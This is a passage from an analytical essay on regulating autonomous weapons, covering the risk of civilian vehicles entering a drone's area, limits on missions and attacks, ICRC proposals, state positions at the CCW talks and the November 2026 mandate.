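The commander's undertaking also has to remain true until the weapon strikes. *Reliability Standards* points out that a sandstorm can make a highly reliable system highly unreliable within an hour. Vehicles arriving in the area can have the same effect.

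Suppose civilian vehicles that are not on a drone's list enter its square of desert at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives during a mission of t hours is

1 − exp(−t/20).

During the harvest, they might arrive once an hour, which changes the formula to 1 − exp(−t).

| Length of mission | Chance of an arrival, usual season | Chance of an arrival, harvest |
|---|---|---|
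| 30 minutes | 2.5% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 9.5% | 86% |
| 12 hours | 45% | More than 99.9% |

Limiting the duration helps, but the same two-hour limit is fairly safe in one season and almost useless in another. Its value depends on how accurately the commander estimates who might arrive. The formula also assumes that vehicles arrive independently, which would be badly wrong if a whole village fled along the same road.

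A limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm even if the commander has never thought of harvesters, though it also spares most of the tanks. If five tanks and a harvester are in the square, and the drone labels all six "tank" and attacks them in random order, the harvester has a 1 in 6 chance of being hit when the drone can attack only once and a 1 in 2 chance when it can attack three times.

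She could also recall the drone if she learned of the harvester in time. The December draft says states should ensure weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that destroys itself after two hours would arguably meet this standard even if nobody could call it back before then. In comments on a later draft, Human Rights Watch urged states to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. That ability lets the commander act on what she learns after launch, provided someone is watching the square and the enemy has not jammed the link.

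In a United Nations transcript from 4 September, the chair explains that the adopted text's definition covers a system that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks. He distinguishes this from attacking a "specific group of targets" that personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. Drones sent against one formation therefore appear to fall outside the definition. But the formation may have scattered before they reach it, as in Just Security's hypothetical attack, and the drones would then search for tanks much as a covered weapon does.

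### Noticing and foreseeing

Requiring the commander to judge the limits before launch makes the task harder in one respect. The officers at Thule only had to notice that something was wrong, whereas its designers had to foresee that the radar would detect the moon. A commander who launches a weapon she can neither watch nor recall must, like the designers, anticipate problems such as the harvester.

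Testing will not always reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, because the testers have to choose which conditions to simulate. An army whose planners come from cities might test its drones against buses and lorries and never think of farm machinery. Making people responsible for knowing the limits protects the farmer only if some of them know enough about the place and tell the person who sets the limits what they know.

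Controlling a place is more dependable than predicting what will happen there. If troops have closed every road into the square and searched it, the commander does not have to wonder whether the next vehicle will be a harvester, an ambulance or a school bus. The theorems on novelty detection show that a program needs some true assumption about unfamiliar objects, and a guarded cordon supplies one by keeping them all out. Armies can do this around their own bases but rarely behind enemy lines, where they are most likely to want a weapon that works without a communications link.

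An opponent can also exploit the limits. If he learns that the drones attack anything shaped like a tank, he can put out decoys or drive farm machines through the area so that the drones are filmed destroying them. If he learns that the drones ignore lorries, he can mount his missiles on lorries. The commander will then be under pressure to add lorries to the target list, and the desert where an anti-tank drone could be used safely will no longer be safe for the new version. She can revise her limits after each mission, but the first mission after the opponent changes his tactics relies on old information.

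The reply still works despite these problems, but only in places that people control or monitor, and only on missions short enough for their knowledge to stay current.

### The Red Cross on unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. It singled out the requirements of predictability and reliability as essential, and said that, together with the ban on uncontrollable effects, they implement the existing law against indiscriminate attacks. The September report no longer mentions those requirements.

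Predictability matters to the reply because a commander can learn a weapon's limits only if it behaves regularly. But a predictable weapon, such as the anti-radiation missile, can still be dangerous in the wrong place. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. *Reliability Standards* compares a weapon to a dog whose owner easily predicts behaviour that baffles a stranger. The engineers of a closed-set classifier can predict with certainty that it will give a harvester one of the labels on its list, but they may have no idea which one.

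A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore have to specify what people must be able to predict. The ICRC's position is narrower than the word "unpredictable" suggests, since the paragraph it defends prohibits using a weapon where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. That rule already depends on the circumstances, much as the article says judgements of reliability should.

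The working paper also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but returned to civilian use before the strike. Even if a weapon recognised the bus perfectly, attacking it would be wrong, because the bus is no longer in military use and its shape does not show this.

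The restriction is a sensible response to the situation reading of the structural premise, which concerns familiar objects in misunderstood circumstances, because it removes from the permitted targets the objects whose status changes most easily. Earlier versions of the text contained it, but it was gone by July. It would not protect the farmer if the weapon mistook his harvester for a tank, because the rule would still permit an attack on a tank.

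The ICRC proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. A soldier can surrender in a second, far faster than a tank can become a civilian vehicle, so a commander's earlier knowledge is an especially poor guide to whether killing that soldier is permissible. The proposal would rule out the trench-clearing machine if it targeted the soldiers, however tightly its users confined it.

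### Is existing law enough?

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, its delegate says that humanitarian law already applies in full and that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons. He adds that the weapons can reduce the negative effects of using force.

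The American position partly overlaps with this. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States objected in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a central phrase of the draft, was a new term and not required by humanitarian law. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing rules and ways of following them. In September 2026 its delegate praised the agreed passages on control and human judgement, and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

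There is a reasonable case for this view. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the rules on doubt, already defines an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the treaty requires. It also requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. A commander who sends a drone into farmland without asking what it might mistake for a tank could break existing law. A general rule can also cover weapons not yet invented, whereas a treaty that set a maximum mission length might soon be out of date.

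But general rules leave open how well a commander must understand her weapon, and states can answer very differently. Before the September text was adopted, Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, put on record that the text's "must" provisions apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It also said that references to human control do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. This second point is a fair reading of a text meant to cover weapons that operate alone. Still, the farmer's protection would then depend partly on whose drone was overhead. Austria warned at the preparatory meeting that a multitude of national interpretations could undermine the law.

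### The mandate of November 2026

The treaty's members met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference works by consensus, so their opposition was enough to block the proposal.

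Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Anews reports that a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* adds that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible.

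The content of the instrument matters as well as its legal status. A binding protocol that required only that people be able to understand a weapon would let the commander launch it without understanding it. A voluntary standard that required her to check the area, keep watching it and keep the ability to stop the attack would protect the farmer better, at least from armies that followed it.
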